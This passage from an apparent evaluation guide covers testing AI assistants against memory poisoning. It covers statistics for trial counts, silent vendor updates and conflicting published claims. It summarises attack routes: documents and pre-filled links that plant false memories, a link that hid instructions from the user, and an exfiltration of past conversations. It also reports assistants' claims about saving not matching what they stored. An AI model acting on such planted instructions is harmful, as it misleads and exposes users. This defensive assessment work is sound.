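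An attack may have succeeded even if the announced save doesn't appear in the list. FORGETMENOT found nothing in Gemini's visible list either, but questions about particular facts recovered up to 42.2% of them. So some of the missing memories could have been stored out of sight, in which case 16 of 25 is too low. Asking a related question in a new session would have helped settle this. The laboratory copy may also be partly responsible, because the researchers had to give Gemini a memory tool they designed themselves.

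### How many trials a comparison needs

Even if the 25 documents had been a random sample, the results would be imprecise. A result of 24 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate between about 80% and 99%, and a result of 22 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate between about 70% and 96%. These ranges overlap too much for the trials to show whether ChatGPT and Kimi differ. For Gemini's 16 out of 25, the range is 45% to 80%.

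A perfect defensive record is also less impressive than it sounds. If attacks succeed at a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing none succeed in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 25 trials, the bound is about 11%, so a product that stored no planted memories in the test could still store them in one of every nine attempts. Bringing the bound below 5% takes 59 trials without a success, and below 1% takes 299. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates the bound closely enough for most purposes.

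Comparing two products takes more trials because both rates are uncertain. A common target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The approximate number of trials for each product is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For true rates of 20% and 10%, this is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01, or about 200 trials per product.

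| True rates | Trials per product |
|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 55 |
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 20% and 15% | 900 |
| 4% and 2% | 1,140 |

The last row matters most for well-protected products. One product may be twice as easy to poison as another, but when both rates are low, a test of ordinary size will probably miss the difference. The assessor should then report that the test couldn't distinguish the products, rather than rank them by which had fewer successful attacks.

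Comparing more products also raises the number of trials needed. Five products make ten pairs, and if all five were equally good, there would be more than a one-in-four chance that at least one pair looked significantly different. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by ten. Distinguishing a 20% rate from a 10% rate then takes about 330 trials per product.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which fails if many of them share an account. One account may happen to have an unusual setting or a different version of the product, and earlier entries may affect later ones. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

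effective trials = actual trials ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

The design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials in each account and *r* measures how similar results from the same account are, from 0 to 1. If a tester runs 20 trials in each of ten accounts and *r* is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 200 trials carry about as much information as 69 independent ones. Two trials in each of 100 accounts would carry about as much as 182. Reusing one document or wording also reduces the information, because trials that share it tend to succeed or fail together.

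Message limits can make it slow to run that many trials. Jarin and colleagues excluded Mistral's assistant because its free plan allowed only about 25 messages a day. If each trial took five messages, 200 trials on one such account would take 40 days, long enough for the product to change during the test. If the vendor's terms allow it, testers could use many accounts in parallel, which would be faster and make the trials more independent.

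If a product stores 5% of planted claims, 200 attempts produce only about ten false memories, far too few to measure how often the product retrieves and uses them. The tester can study these later stages of an attack separately, as the laboratory researchers did, by asking the product, as the user, to save a few hundred false memories. These memories may carry a different source label from planted ones, so the tester should check whether the product treats the two alike before combining the rates.

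## How silent changes date a result

A test with several hundred trials can take weeks, and the vendor may change the product during that time. Most of an assistant runs on the vendor's own servers, so it can change without users installing anything. If the vendor doesn't announce the change, results from before and after it look like results for the same product. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, count a change as announced only if the vendor links it to a named version and to the date it took effect.

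Researchers have studied this problem since at least 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Recent audits such as *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) still cite that paper, but its results describe models from 2023 and are now only of historical interest.

### What a vendor can change

| What changes | Possible effect on a memory test | What a user might see |
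|---|---|---|
| The model | It becomes more or less willing to save a stranger's claim | A new name in the menu or a release note, but nothing if the vendor keeps the old name |
| The system prompt | The assistant saves different things, or starts asking first | Nothing, unless the vendor publishes the prompt or someone extracts it |
| The memory tool or background summary | Claims get in by a new channel or last longer | New controls after a large change, often nothing after a small one |
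| Filters | Attacks stop working, or legitimate saves do | Nothing |
| Default settings | New accounts start with memory on or off | The settings page of a new account |
| Features given only to some accounts | Two testers get different products | The feature itself, but only in the accounts that have it |

Filters and the system prompt can change a gating score overnight, and they are also the hardest to observe. Release notes don't help much. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their models, and eight keep public release notes, but only two flag changes that affect safety. Seven of the nine also run a consumer chatbot, and none of those discloses which exact version of a model the chatbot is using. (One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence.)

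A model can change without its name changing. DeepSeek kept one name, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases over 19 months. In October 2026 OpenAI improved how GPT-6 Pro uses plugins and tools without renaming it, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI announced that change, but a tester who recorded only "GPT-6 Pro" could not tell which version they had tested. If a model saves memories by calling a tool, a change in how it uses tools could also change the injection rate.

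Two accounts can also have different versions of an assistant on the same day. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in ChatGPT to paying users on October 7 and to free users a day later, with a different model for each group. Where OpenAI offers the option, users can switch between the improved memory and the older list of saved entries.

The age of an account can also affect a result. Anthropic says Claude's memory is on by default for each member of most Team and Enterprise organizations created on or after October 31, 2026. In older organizations, it stays off until the member turns it on. New accounts are usually best for testing because they have no history, but a tester who created a Team account in November 2026 would be measuring a default that most existing customers don't have.

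### What happened to FORGETMENOT's sample

Jarin and colleagues ran their audit through June and July 2026, while ChatGPT was changing. OpenAI announced its new memory system on June 4, according to the technology news site Thurrott. On June 12, users gained new controls for deleting what the memory summary contains, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), a log of changes to the ChatGPT site. The steps for deleting a memory could therefore differ between a session in early June and one in July. Readers could tell the two apart if each session had its own published date.

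The list of products changed too. Jarin and colleagues considered nine assistants and tested five. They report that Meta AI and Perplexity, an AI search service, had long-term memory in early 2026 but dropped it during the study. They excluded Grok because its bot detection made their program unreliable, and Mistral's assistant because of its daily message limit.

Meta's pages don't settle the claim about Meta AI. Meta describes how the assistant saves details about a user, either on request or by itself, so the feature has existed at some point. But Meta dates the page only as "12 weeks ago", so it could describe the assistant before, during or after the study. Meta could plausibly have removed the feature, though this is a guess. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced a new model for Meta AI in April, and a company that rebuilds an assistant may not bring every feature across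 at once.

The evidence on Perplexity conflicts. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity releases Brain Memory System for Perplexity Computer* mentions a memory upgrade in late February, which fits the first half of the claim. But on June 19, in the middle of the audit, Perplexity launched a new memory system called Brain, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Brain was available only on the expensive Max plans, and it tracks an agent's work rather than personal preferences. DeleteMe, a privacy company, describes an ordinary memory feature that users can clear or switch off, but its guide is undated. The claim that Perplexity dropped long-term memory is therefore too broad, although it may well be true of the free accounts the audit used. A dated screenshot of the settings page would have settled both cases.

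Exclusions can bias a comparison even when each one is reasonable. Products whose memory changes quickly are the most likely to drop out, so the remaining ones make the market look more stable than it is. Bot detection removes a product for a reason that could be related to its security. A vendor that works hard to block automated visitors might also protect memory carefully, but the comparison can't show whether it does.

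According to Mistral's *What is the Memories feature?*, its assistant can save details automatically as well as on request. But of the assistants with memory that Jarin and colleagues list, only Mistral's had memory off by default. A comparison of default settings that leaves Mistral out would make it look as if every assistant with memory has it on by default.

If an assessor tests only five of nine candidate products, the best of the five could rank anywhere from first to fifth among all nine. The assessor should therefore list every candidate and mark the excluded ones "not tested", with the reason and the date.

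### Ways to detect a change

The simplest method is to repeat the same tests on a schedule, with the same documents, tasks and settings. The tester adds control prompts that a new protection shouldn't affect, such as direct requests to remember a harmless fact and questions that don't involve memory.

Suppose the injection rate falls. If direct requests still work and ordinary answers look the same, the vendor has probably added a filter or a rule. If direct requests fail too, memory itself may be broken or switched off. If ordinary answers have changed in length or style, the vendor may have replaced the model, so every rate that depends on the model's judgment needs to be measured again.

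Testers should run the tests on several accounts in more than one region and examine each account separately, because an overall fall from 20% to 10% could mean that every account got a weak protection or that half the accounts got a complete one. Archived copies of the vendor's pages can then help narrow down when the change happened.

Researchers can also test statistically whether two sets of outputs come from the same system. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), an auditor sends prompts to a model and compares the replies with a reference set. Nobody outside OpenAI has a reference copy of ChatGPT, but an auditor can use last month's replies as the reference set. If June's replies resemble one another more than they resemble July's, something has probably changed.

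*You've Changed* (2025) relies on simple features of the text, such as the number of words, and compares them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each length, the tester works out what share of the replies are that long or shorter, once for each batch:

D = the largest gap between the two shares at any length

With 100 replies in each batch, a gap must be at least about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level. If 70% of June's replies had 150 words or fewer and 50% of July's did, the gap would be 0.20, just above that threshold.

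Such checks can be cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that records the probability a model assigns to a single word or word fragment. It costs an estimated $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. The researchers monitored 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes.

It's hard to know how many of these suspected changes were real. When the researchers asked about earlier ones, two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The monitoring adds up to roughly 63 years across all the services, so even if every alarm was false, the method averaged only about 0.6 false alarms per service per year. The figures don't show how many changes the method missed.

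That method needs probabilities, which chatbot websites don't display. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents one that needs only the text. The method searches for prompts on which the model is nearly undecided between answers, because a tiny change to the model can greatly alter its mix of answers to them. The method's developers report that it detects changes about as well as methods that use probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

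Testers can measure the error rates of any of these methods on the product they are studying. Two batches from the same account on the same day should match, so the false alarm rate is the share of such pairs that trigger an alarm. Choosing a different model from the product's menu creates a known change, so the detection rate is the share of these switches that trigger one.

These methods work best as an early warning that it is time to repeat the memory tests. They can't replace those tests, because they were built mostly for programming interfaces, and the website may use a different version of the model. They would also miss a filter that acts only when the assistant tries to save something. Testers should read the vendor's terms before automating anything, because six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined restrict benchmarking or could discourage it through their terms.

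### Distinguishing a real fall from chance

Suppose a product stores 20 of 100 planted claims in the first test and 8 of 100 in a later one. Across both tests the rate is 14%, and the standard comparison of two proportions gives:

z = (0.20 − 0.08) ÷ √[0.14 × 0.86 × (1/100 + 1/100)] ≈ 2.4

Anything above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so the fall looks real. But a tester who repeats the test every month has twelve chances a year to be wrong. If nothing has changed and the retests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

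1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

If the tester compares every month with the same first test, the comparisons all share that test's error and the chance is nearer 32%, which is still far too high.

The correction described earlier for comparing several products works here too. Dividing the 5% threshold by twelve retests gives 0.42%, which requires a z of about 2.87. The fall from 20 to 8 no longer qualifies, because a fall from 20 would have to reach 6 or lower. With this stricter threshold, a single retest would detect a true drop from 20% to 8% only about a third of the time, compared with about 70% under the ordinary threshold.

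A sensible compromise is to run more trials when a difference passes the ordinary threshold, and to report a change only when it passes the stricter one. If another 100 trials that month produced 8 more successes, the comparison would be 16 in 200 against 20 in 100, which gives a z of about 3.0 and passes the stricter threshold. The tester should decide on the number of extra trials in advance, because adding trials until the result becomes significant would bring back the false alarms.

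Nobody can add trials to the first test later, because the version of the product it measured may no longer exist, so it makes sense to run the largest batch of trials at the start.

### When only the known test stops working

Even a real fall in the injection rate may show only that the vendor has built filters for published attacks. Microsoft lists blocking known injection patterns among its protections for Copilot. These filters are useful because many of the companies that plant promotional memories probably copy ready-made prompts. But they may not stop someone who rewrites the attack, as Rehberger did in 2024 when his original wording stopped working on ChatGPT.

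Testers can check how general a fix is by holding back some of their tests. Before testing begins, the tester writes 200 attack documents and splits them randomly in half. The tester uses the first half and can publish it. The second half stays private, and no vendor's product reads it until the injection rate falls or the vendor announces a fix. Because the split was random, the two halves should succeed about equally often unless the vendor has targeted the first.

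share of the improvement that carries over = fall on held-back tests ÷ fall on known tests

In these invented examples, attacks originally succeeded 20% of the time:

| Known tests now | Held-back tests now | Improvement that carries over | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 11% | A filter tuned to the known tests |
| 2% | 10% | 56% | A partly general protection |
| 2% | 3% | 94% | A general protection |

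With 100 trials of each kind, chance is very unlikely to produce the difference in the top row (z of about 3.8).

A held-back document is fresh only once, because running it on a live product sends it to the vendor's servers. A tester who wanted 50 new documents every month would need 600 a year. Having more than one person write them also helps, since a filter might learn one author's habits. Abraham and Bucknall similarly suggest rotating tests and keeping some private, but they expect this only to reduce the problem. An attacker who keeps adjusting to the defense could still do better than any document written in advance.

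### Rules for dating and expiring a score

How long a score should last depends on how often the product changes. If relevant changes arrive at random, at an average of *c* a year, the chance that a score still describes the product after *t* years is:

chance of no change = e^(−ct)

Suspected changes in the model services above occurred at a rate of 0.6 a year. At that rate, a score has a 55% chance of lasting a year. An assistant with memory has more parts that can change. If it changed four times a year (an invented figure), a score would have a 37% chance of lasting three months. The time limits below are judgments based on this reasoning, not an established standard.

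1. Give every cell in a comparison its own first and last day of testing, along with the model name and memory version that the product showed on those days.
2. Test all the products in the same few weeks, alternating between them. If one result is months older than another, publish both but don't rank them.
3. When a vendor announces a change, expire only the scores it could affect. A new memory system affects nearly all of them. A new model affects injection and usage rates but probably not whether there is a delete button. A new default affects only comparisons at default settings.
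4. Expire every attack rate after three months, even if nothing seems to have changed. Scores for visible controls can last six months, since a quick look at the settings page is enough to renew them.
5. If the control questions show a shift that nobody can explain, mark the score "under review" until someone repeats the memory tests.
6. Expire bad scores on the same schedule as good ones, but keep the weakness on record with the date someone last reproduced it. Otherwise a vendor could erase a bad result by releasing a new model.
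7. Allow attack rates to last up to six months if the vendor publishes dated notices of changes to its system prompts, filters and memory tools, and monthly spot checks agree with them. Abraham and Bucknall propose making vendors log changes to most of these parts, and longer-lasting scores would give vendors a reason to start before any law requires it.

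## Why published comparisons disagree

Many published comparisons of AI assistants have no date, so readers can't easily tell whether two of them contradict each other or describe different versions of a product. When a score has an expiry date, readers can at least judge how old it is.

### Two accounts of the same links

Sources disagree, for example, about how assistants handle the pre-filled links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. *AI Memory Poisoning in the Wild*, a demonstration page by an individual, Giri, reports that Claude puts the prompt in the text box, shows a warning and waits for the user to send it, and that Google removed the feature from Gemini. Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* reports that such links run immediately in both assistants, with no confirmation or warning. Neither page is dated, but both cite Microsoft's February 2026 study, so both are later than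 that.

Neither page gives the account, plan or app version behind its claims. Reflectiz, which sells a service that monitors websites for these links, inspected the buttons on two companies' sites. Its page shows what the links contain but describes no test of what happened after a click. One company's buttons opened ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Grok, and the other example was a button for Grok. Reflectiz gives no example for Gemini.

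Elad Luz of Oasis Security, which sells security products for AI agents, published first-hand evidence about Claude in two 2026 reports. *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click*, published in March, reported that a link to Claude's website fills the text box and the user has to press Enter. *PromptFiction*, published in July, described a different kind of link, which opens Claude Desktop, the app for computers. Those links sent the prompt automatically until Anthropic fixed the app in version 1.1.2321. Oasis Security's technical report on that flaw, *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme*, says that links to the website only fill the box.

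Giri's account therefore holds for the website, at least from March to July 2026. Reflectiz would have been right about Claude Desktop before the fix, but the address it gives belongs to the website. The warning is less certain because Luz doesn't mention one. Anthropic may have added it later or may show it only for some prompts.

Having to press Enter can also protect users less than it seems to. Luz found that a link could carry instructions that didn't appear in the text box, so the user saw only a harmless request and unknowingly sent the rest. Anthropic had fixed this by the time Luz published. A tester who had recorded only "does not send automatically" would have given Claude credit for letting users review the prompt, even though they couldn't see all of it.

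Giri also seems to be right that Gemini doesn't run prompts from links, but probably wrong that Google removed the feature. According to the Chrome Web Store listing for the browser add-on *Prompt Runner for Google Gemini*, Gemini doesn't support this by default. yonson2 offers a similar add-on in *Gemini Query Prompt*. In the forum thread *Extension for Gemini Web*, a user complains of looking for a workaround "since forever", which suggests that the feature never existed. Google documents a different shortcut, in which the user types "@gemini" and a prompt into Chrome's address bar. Each of these sources is weak, but the add-ons would be unnecessary if Gemini already ran prompts from links. They could also mislead a tester who had installed one, because prompts would run at once.

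The two pages agree about ChatGPT, but both may be wrong. Links ran automatically in April 2025, when Tenable reported the problem. OpenAI said on April 30 that every user had the fix, but Tenable found six days later that the problem persisted. In July, OpenAI said it had added a check on a label that browsers attach to each request. The label shows whether the user came from another website or went straight to the address. OpenAI didn't publish the exact rule, but such a check could stop a link clicked on a company's page but let the same link run when entered in the address bar.

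Some user reports fit that explanation. In November 2025, a user replying to Jeloudev's *Copilot Web App* (2025) said that an address-bar shortcut still gave instant answers from ChatGPT. In *It's Dead Jim?*, an undated forum thread, another user complains that a similar shortcut stopped working the day before and now halts at the prompt box. By January 31, 2026, eeriemyxi's *ChatGPT Auto Submit Query* (2026) offered an add-on that sends the prompt automatically, and explained that ChatGPT omits this feature for security reasons.

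The best evidence therefore suggests that ChatGPT was filling in the prompt box and waiting for the user to send the prompt before either Giri or Reflectiz wrote. OpenAI could have changed this behavior back, or Giri could have pasted the link into the address bar. The agreement between Giri and Reflectiz adds little evidence, because both draw on Microsoft's study, which describes these prompts as running automatically.

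Even that study may have been out of date about one of Microsoft's own products. On November 7, 2025, Jeloudev reported that links to consumer Copilot no longer filled the chat box, and asked whether Microsoft had intended the change. The only reply in Microsoft's name was AI-generated. Three months later, Microsoft still listed that link format among its examples.

### Who compared what

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* makes the broader claim, in its summary, that memory poisoning has been "demonstrated" against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The article reports on Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, which presents research from Forcepoint, a security company.

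The table covers these three pages, Microsoft's study and the two main experiments on named assistants. It leaves out MPBench and MemoryDojo, which compare agents and memory systems that developers install.

| Publisher | Date | Products and plans | What it compares | Evidence | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Link formats for five assistants; plans not stated | Attempts to plant memories | 50 prompts found in email traffic | Sells Copilot and security software |
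| Pulipaka and colleagues | May 2026 | Six models; four websites | Storage, retrieval and use of false memories | Laboratory copies, plus 25 selected attacks per website | None apparent; funded by SPAR, a research program |
| Jarin and colleagues | Tests in June and July 2026 | Five products, free accounts | Storage, visibility and deletion of true facts | About 3,800 sessions on live products | None apparent; public and charitable funding |
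| Giri | After February 2026 | Seven assistants; plans not stated | Whether links run | Labels such as "vulnerable", with no test records | Promotes the author's research |
| Reflectiz | After February 2026 | Four assistants; plans not stated | Whether links run | Buttons on two companies' websites | Sells monitoring for such links |
| TechRadar | Probably July 2026 or later | Four products; plans not stated | Whether anyone has demonstrated poisoning | Forcepoint's research and earlier papers | Reports on a company that sells AI security |

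A commercial interest suggests which errors to look for, though it doesn't make a claim false. Reflectiz has more potential customers if the links work in every assistant, so its statement that all four assistants run them needs more checking than its transcripts of the prompts. Microsoft has a reason to present the threat as serious and its own product as well protected. The users who complained about broken shortcuts had nothing to sell, and their complaints happened to record a security change.

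Academic researchers, too, have an incentive to emphasize high numbers, which attract readers. The abstract by Pulipaka and colleagues gives the very high injection rates for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 but not Claude's low rate for action goals, so someone who reads only the abstract will miss how much the models differ.

### Two studies, twelve orderings

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini appear in both main studies. The next table ranks them on 12 measures, with the best result for the user first. The laboratory rows use GPT-5.4 in place of ChatGPT.

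| Study | Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | 1. Behavior goals stored, optimized attack | Claude | Gemini | ChatGPT |
| | 2. Behavior goals stored, simple attack | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
| | 3. As in 1, with a plain instruction against it | Gemini | Claude | ChatGPT |
| | 4. Behavior goals, end to end | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
| | 5. Action goals, end to end | Claude | Gemini | ChatGPT |
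| | 6. Selected attacks on live websites | Gemini | ChatGPT and Claude tie | |
| Jarin and colleagues | 7. Facts stored from pasted text with cues | Gemini | Claude | ChatGPT |
| | 8. Saves the assistant acknowledged | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
| | 9. Extra facts stored because of cues | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
| | 10. Facts missing from the visible list | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
| | 11. Facts disclosed after deletion | Claude | Gemini | ChatGPT |
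| | 12. Safe responses to indirect questions | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |

Each assistant comes first on at least three measures and last on at least one, so a publisher could support almost any headline with a true result. Some of the gaps are small enough to be chance, including those between ChatGPT and Claude in row 4, Gemini and ChatGPT in row 5, and Gemini and Claude in row 7.

ChatGPT ranks last in row 1 but first in row 4 because the rows measure different stages. GPT-5.4 stored nearly all the false preferences but relied on them less than the other two models did. Row 5 also covers all the stages, but for action goals. Claude ranks first there because it rarely stored those goals.

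ChatGPT and Gemini rank in opposite order in rows 1 and 2 because the attacks differ in effort. The simple attack, the fake user review, rarely worked on GPT-5.4 but often worked on Gemini. The optimized attack worked on both, and slightly more often on GPT-5.4. A buyer worried about copied marketing prompts might reasonably give some weight to row 2, but row 1 is more relevant to someone who expects a determined attacker.

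Gemini ranks first in row 3 because of one added sentence. Nobody outside Google knows whether the real product contains such a sentence, so the row can't be used to raise or lower Gemini's rating.

Row 6 would be the most misleading on its own. The researchers tried only attacks that had already worked on the same model, so the row doesn't show that Claude is as easy to poison as ChatGPT, even though it appears to.

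The audit by Jarin and colleagues also contains reversals. Rows 7 and 8 differ because an assistant's statements about saving don't reliably match what it saved.

Row 9 puts ChatGPT first mainly because it had already stored so much. It held 67 of the 83 facts without any cues, so the cues could add at most 16, and they added three. A fairer measure divides the increase by the room that was left:

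share of remaining facts added = facts added ÷ (83 − facts already stored)

| Product | Stored without cues | Added with cues | Share of remaining facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 | 3 | 19% |
| Gemini | 28 | 9 | 16% |
| Claude | 26 | 13 | 23% |
| Copilot | 33 | 21 | 42% |

On this measure, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are close together, and only Copilot stands out. The audit's abstract could also confuse readers because it gives Copilot's increase as 25%, when the figure is in percentage points. A relative increase of 25% would take Copilot from 33 facts to about 41, but it actually went to 54.

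ChatGPT is also first in row 12, with safe responses (withholding the fact while still trying to help) to 47.4% of the indirect questions, compared with 44.4% for Claude. An assistant can store a great deal and still be careful about revealing it. Such care helps protect a medical history from a nosy colleague, but probably does little against a planted brand preference, which the assistant has no reason to withhold.

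The subscription plan and the test date could also affect results, but neither study isolates their effects. Jarin and colleagues used free accounts. In the website trials, Pulipaka and colleagues used ChatGPT with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons for longer before answering. They also finished before OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's memory. An assessor can list plan and date as possible causes of a difference in results but can't estimate how much of it they explain.

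The two studies contradict each other much less than their headlines suggest. Their most comparable results are in rows 1 and 7, which both measure storage from text that someone else could have written. ChatGPT came last in both, well behind Claude. The results differ for Gemini, which stored much more than Claude in the laboratory but about the same amount on the live product. Two likely reasons are the laboratory's homemade memory tool and the audit's use of true facts.

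### What "demonstrated" leaves out

TechRadar's summary presents the claim about the four products as part of Forcepoint's findings, but Faizan tested none of them. His example, which he calls a concept rather than a full attack, is a short Python program that imitates a careless travel assistant. The program saves a planted sentence from a web page because he wrote it to do so. It shows how poisoning works but is not evidence about any commercial assistant.

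The article also reports that MINJA, an attack presented in 2025, planted false records more than 95% of the time in tests. Those tests used three models, including GPT-4o-mini, but none of the four products. MINJA's attacker also messages the assistant directly, while the attacker in this comparison controls only outside content. TechRadar does mention a later paper's point that the tests used idealized conditions.

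There is some support elsewhere for the claim, but it varies a lot from product to product.

| Product | Public evidence | What the user had to do | What "demonstrated" hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Documents, images and web comments planted memories | Ask about the material | OpenAI fixed several routes for stealing data, but announced no fix for the writes themselves |
| Gemini | A document planted invented facts | Open the document, then give a common reply | Google rated both likelihood and impact as low |
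| Claude | 24 of 25 selected attacks worked on the website | Give Claude the document with an ordinary task | Few attacks with action goals had worked in the laboratory |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft credits outside researchers' reports, without giving their steps | Not stated | Several reported behaviors no longer occurred when tested |

Each step an attack requires from the user reduces the number of people exposed. Suppose 1,000 people receive a poisoned document and 200 of them give it to their assistant. An attack that needs nothing more can reach all 200. If the attack also needs the user to give a particular reply, and 30% of those users do, only 60 are exposed. Both attacks can accurately be called "demonstrated", so the term doesn't distinguish between them.

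The word also covers very different harms, from a biased drink recommendation to the theft of every later conversation. It may even include attacks that add nothing to memory. For example, Luz showed that a malicious link could make Claude send out a user's past conversations. That attack is serious, but it didn't add a false memory, so it belongs under exfiltration hardening rather than write gating.

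Akto's *Memory Poisoning in AI Agents*, another security vendor's summary, takes only one sentence to give the dates of the ZombieAgent report and its fix, so readers can see that the demonstration describes an older version of ChatGPT.

### A procedure for reconciling two comparisons

When two comparisons seem to conflict, an assessor can work through these steps and stop as soon as one explains the difference.

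1. Rewrite each claim as a sentence that gives the product, surface, plan, version, test date, user's actions and outcome. Mark missing details "unknown" instead of guessing them.
2. Trace each claim to a test. If there isn't one, set the claim aside. If both claims rest on the same test, count them as one.
3. Compare the outcomes. Storing a memory and acting on it are different results, as are saving a true fact and saving a false one. Publish both results without ranking one against the other.
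4. Look for a fix, new model or new default between the test dates. If there was one, each claim may be true for its own date.
5. Compare the attacks and how each study chose its cases. A weak attack that fails doesn't contradict a strong one that succeeds.
6. Check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.
7. If the claims still conflict, treat them as a real contradiction. Repeat both methods on the same day, with new accounts and a clean browser.

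The second step resolves the dispute over Claude's links. Once the assessor specifies the website as the surface, Luz's tests support one answer and Reflectiz describes no test for the other. The third step resolves the difference between the two main studies over Gemini and Claude, because one measured false memories in a laboratory copy and the other true facts in the product.

ChatGPT's links take a prompt as far as the last step, which is sending it. The tester would put a button on their own website that links to ChatGPT with a prompt asking it to remember a canary value. They would click the button, then paste the same address into the address bar of a second account, and record whether the prompt is sent automatically each time. This would take a few minutes and show how ChatGPT behaves that day, but not what Giri saw on an unknown date.

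## Combining the evidence into a rating

After an assessor has reconciled the published results, each product still has half a dozen scores, but most people just want to know which product to use. The assessor can add the scores into one total, publish them side by side as a profile, or set minimum requirements. The following example uses two invented products, scored on the 0 to 4 scales described earlier, to show how much this choice matters. To keep the arithmetic short, it leaves out deletion and gives scope one score instead of two.

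| Criterion | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | 3 | 1 |
| Visibility | 2 | 4 |
| Scope | 3 | 2 |
| Provenance | 1 | 2 |
| Exfiltration hardening | 1 | 3 |
| Administrator policy | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 13 |

### A single total

A total is quick to read, and it makes the assessor commit to a view of what matters. With equal weights, A wins by 14 to 13. Now consider a freelancer who has no administrator and worries most about spotting false entries and losing clients' data. Doubling visibility and exfiltration hardening and dropping administrator policy gives:

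A: 3 + (2 × 2) + 3 + 1 + (2 × 1) = 13

B: 1 + (2 × 4) + 2 + 2 + (2 × 3) = 19

Dropping only administrator policy would put B ahead, 12 to 10. Equal weights are also a choice, and they suit a buyer who cares as much about administrator policy as about gating. If someone split 100 points of weight among the six criteria at random, with every split equally likely, A would lead about 58% of the time, which describes the two products much better than "A wins" does.

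Adding the levels also makes sense only if every step on every scale is worth the same, but the levels just rank the controls. Renumbering the exfiltration levels as 0, 1, 2, 6 and 8 would keep their order but put B ahead 16 to 14, even with equal weights.

Total scores rank two products reliably when one scores at least as high as the other on every criterion and higher on at least one. No choice of positive weights, and no renumbering of the scores that keeps their order, can then reverse the result. Assessors should look for such pairs first, because only their rankings don't depend on somebody's preferences.

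### A profile by criterion

A profile keeps the six scores separate. It shows that A is better at keeping out false memories and B is better at preventing data leaks, which the totals of 14 and 13 hide. Its weakness is that readers may turn it into a recommendation anyway.

That happened to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In 2014 it published the *Secure Messaging Scorecard*, a grid of messaging apps with seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the provider could read users' messages. The scorecard gave no totals and warned readers not to treat the results as endorsements, but readers could easily count each app's ticks.

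Musiani and Ermoshina interviewed the people behind the grid for *What is a Good Secure Messaging Tool?* (2017). One said EFF had meant it as a checklist for developers, but users took it as advice, and the staff worried that this could endanger people in countries such as Syria and Egypt. Another recalled security researchers complaining that some tools had every tick and still weren't good. EFF archived the grid in August 2016.

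The staff then planned to sort apps into tiers, with a written explanation for each app. The top tier would be empty because they knew of no app that deserved it. In 2018 EFF gave up on a replacement guide. It said the scorecard format had "dangerously oversimplified" the question, and that it couldn't describe many popular apps consistently and completely for readers in different situations. EFF explained that someone who fears a spouse with access to their phone may care more about disappearing messages than about encryption.

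This is a serious warning for anyone rating assistants, because the grid failed even though it was already a profile that kept the criteria separate. A comparison of memory protections is easier in one respect, since it assumes a single kind of attacker, who controls only outside content. It still has to name the harm it is about, because someone who asks an assistant for medical advice needs different protections from someone who lets it send email. The empty tier also applies here, so if no product reaches level 4, the assessor should leave that level empty instead of moving the best product up.

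### Minimum requirements

With minimum requirements, a high score on one criterion can't make up for a low score on another. A finance team that needs at least 3 for gating and 2 for administrator policy would choose A. The freelancer, who needs at least 2 for visibility and 2 for exfiltration hardening, would choose B. A buyer who needs at least 2 for both gating and exfiltration hardening would reject both products, a result that can't be read from their total scores.

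With thresholds, a product that just misses one is rated no better than a product with no protection, and a vendor has little reason to improve a product that has already passed. Choosing thresholds also takes as much judgment as choosing weights.

A pass-or-fail result can also hide failures. AV-Comparatives, an antivirus testing lab, certifies products that watch company computers for attacks. Its *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) lists the nine that passed and, by policy, omits any that failed, so a reader can't tell whether a missing product failed or never took part. A memory rating should list every candidate as "met", "not met" or "not shown".

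For most purposes, it is probably best for the assessor to publish a profile of each assistant, so that buyers can rule out those that fall below their own minimums and compare the rest. If the assessor also publishes a total score, readers should be able to change the weights.

### What happens when the tester doesn't rank

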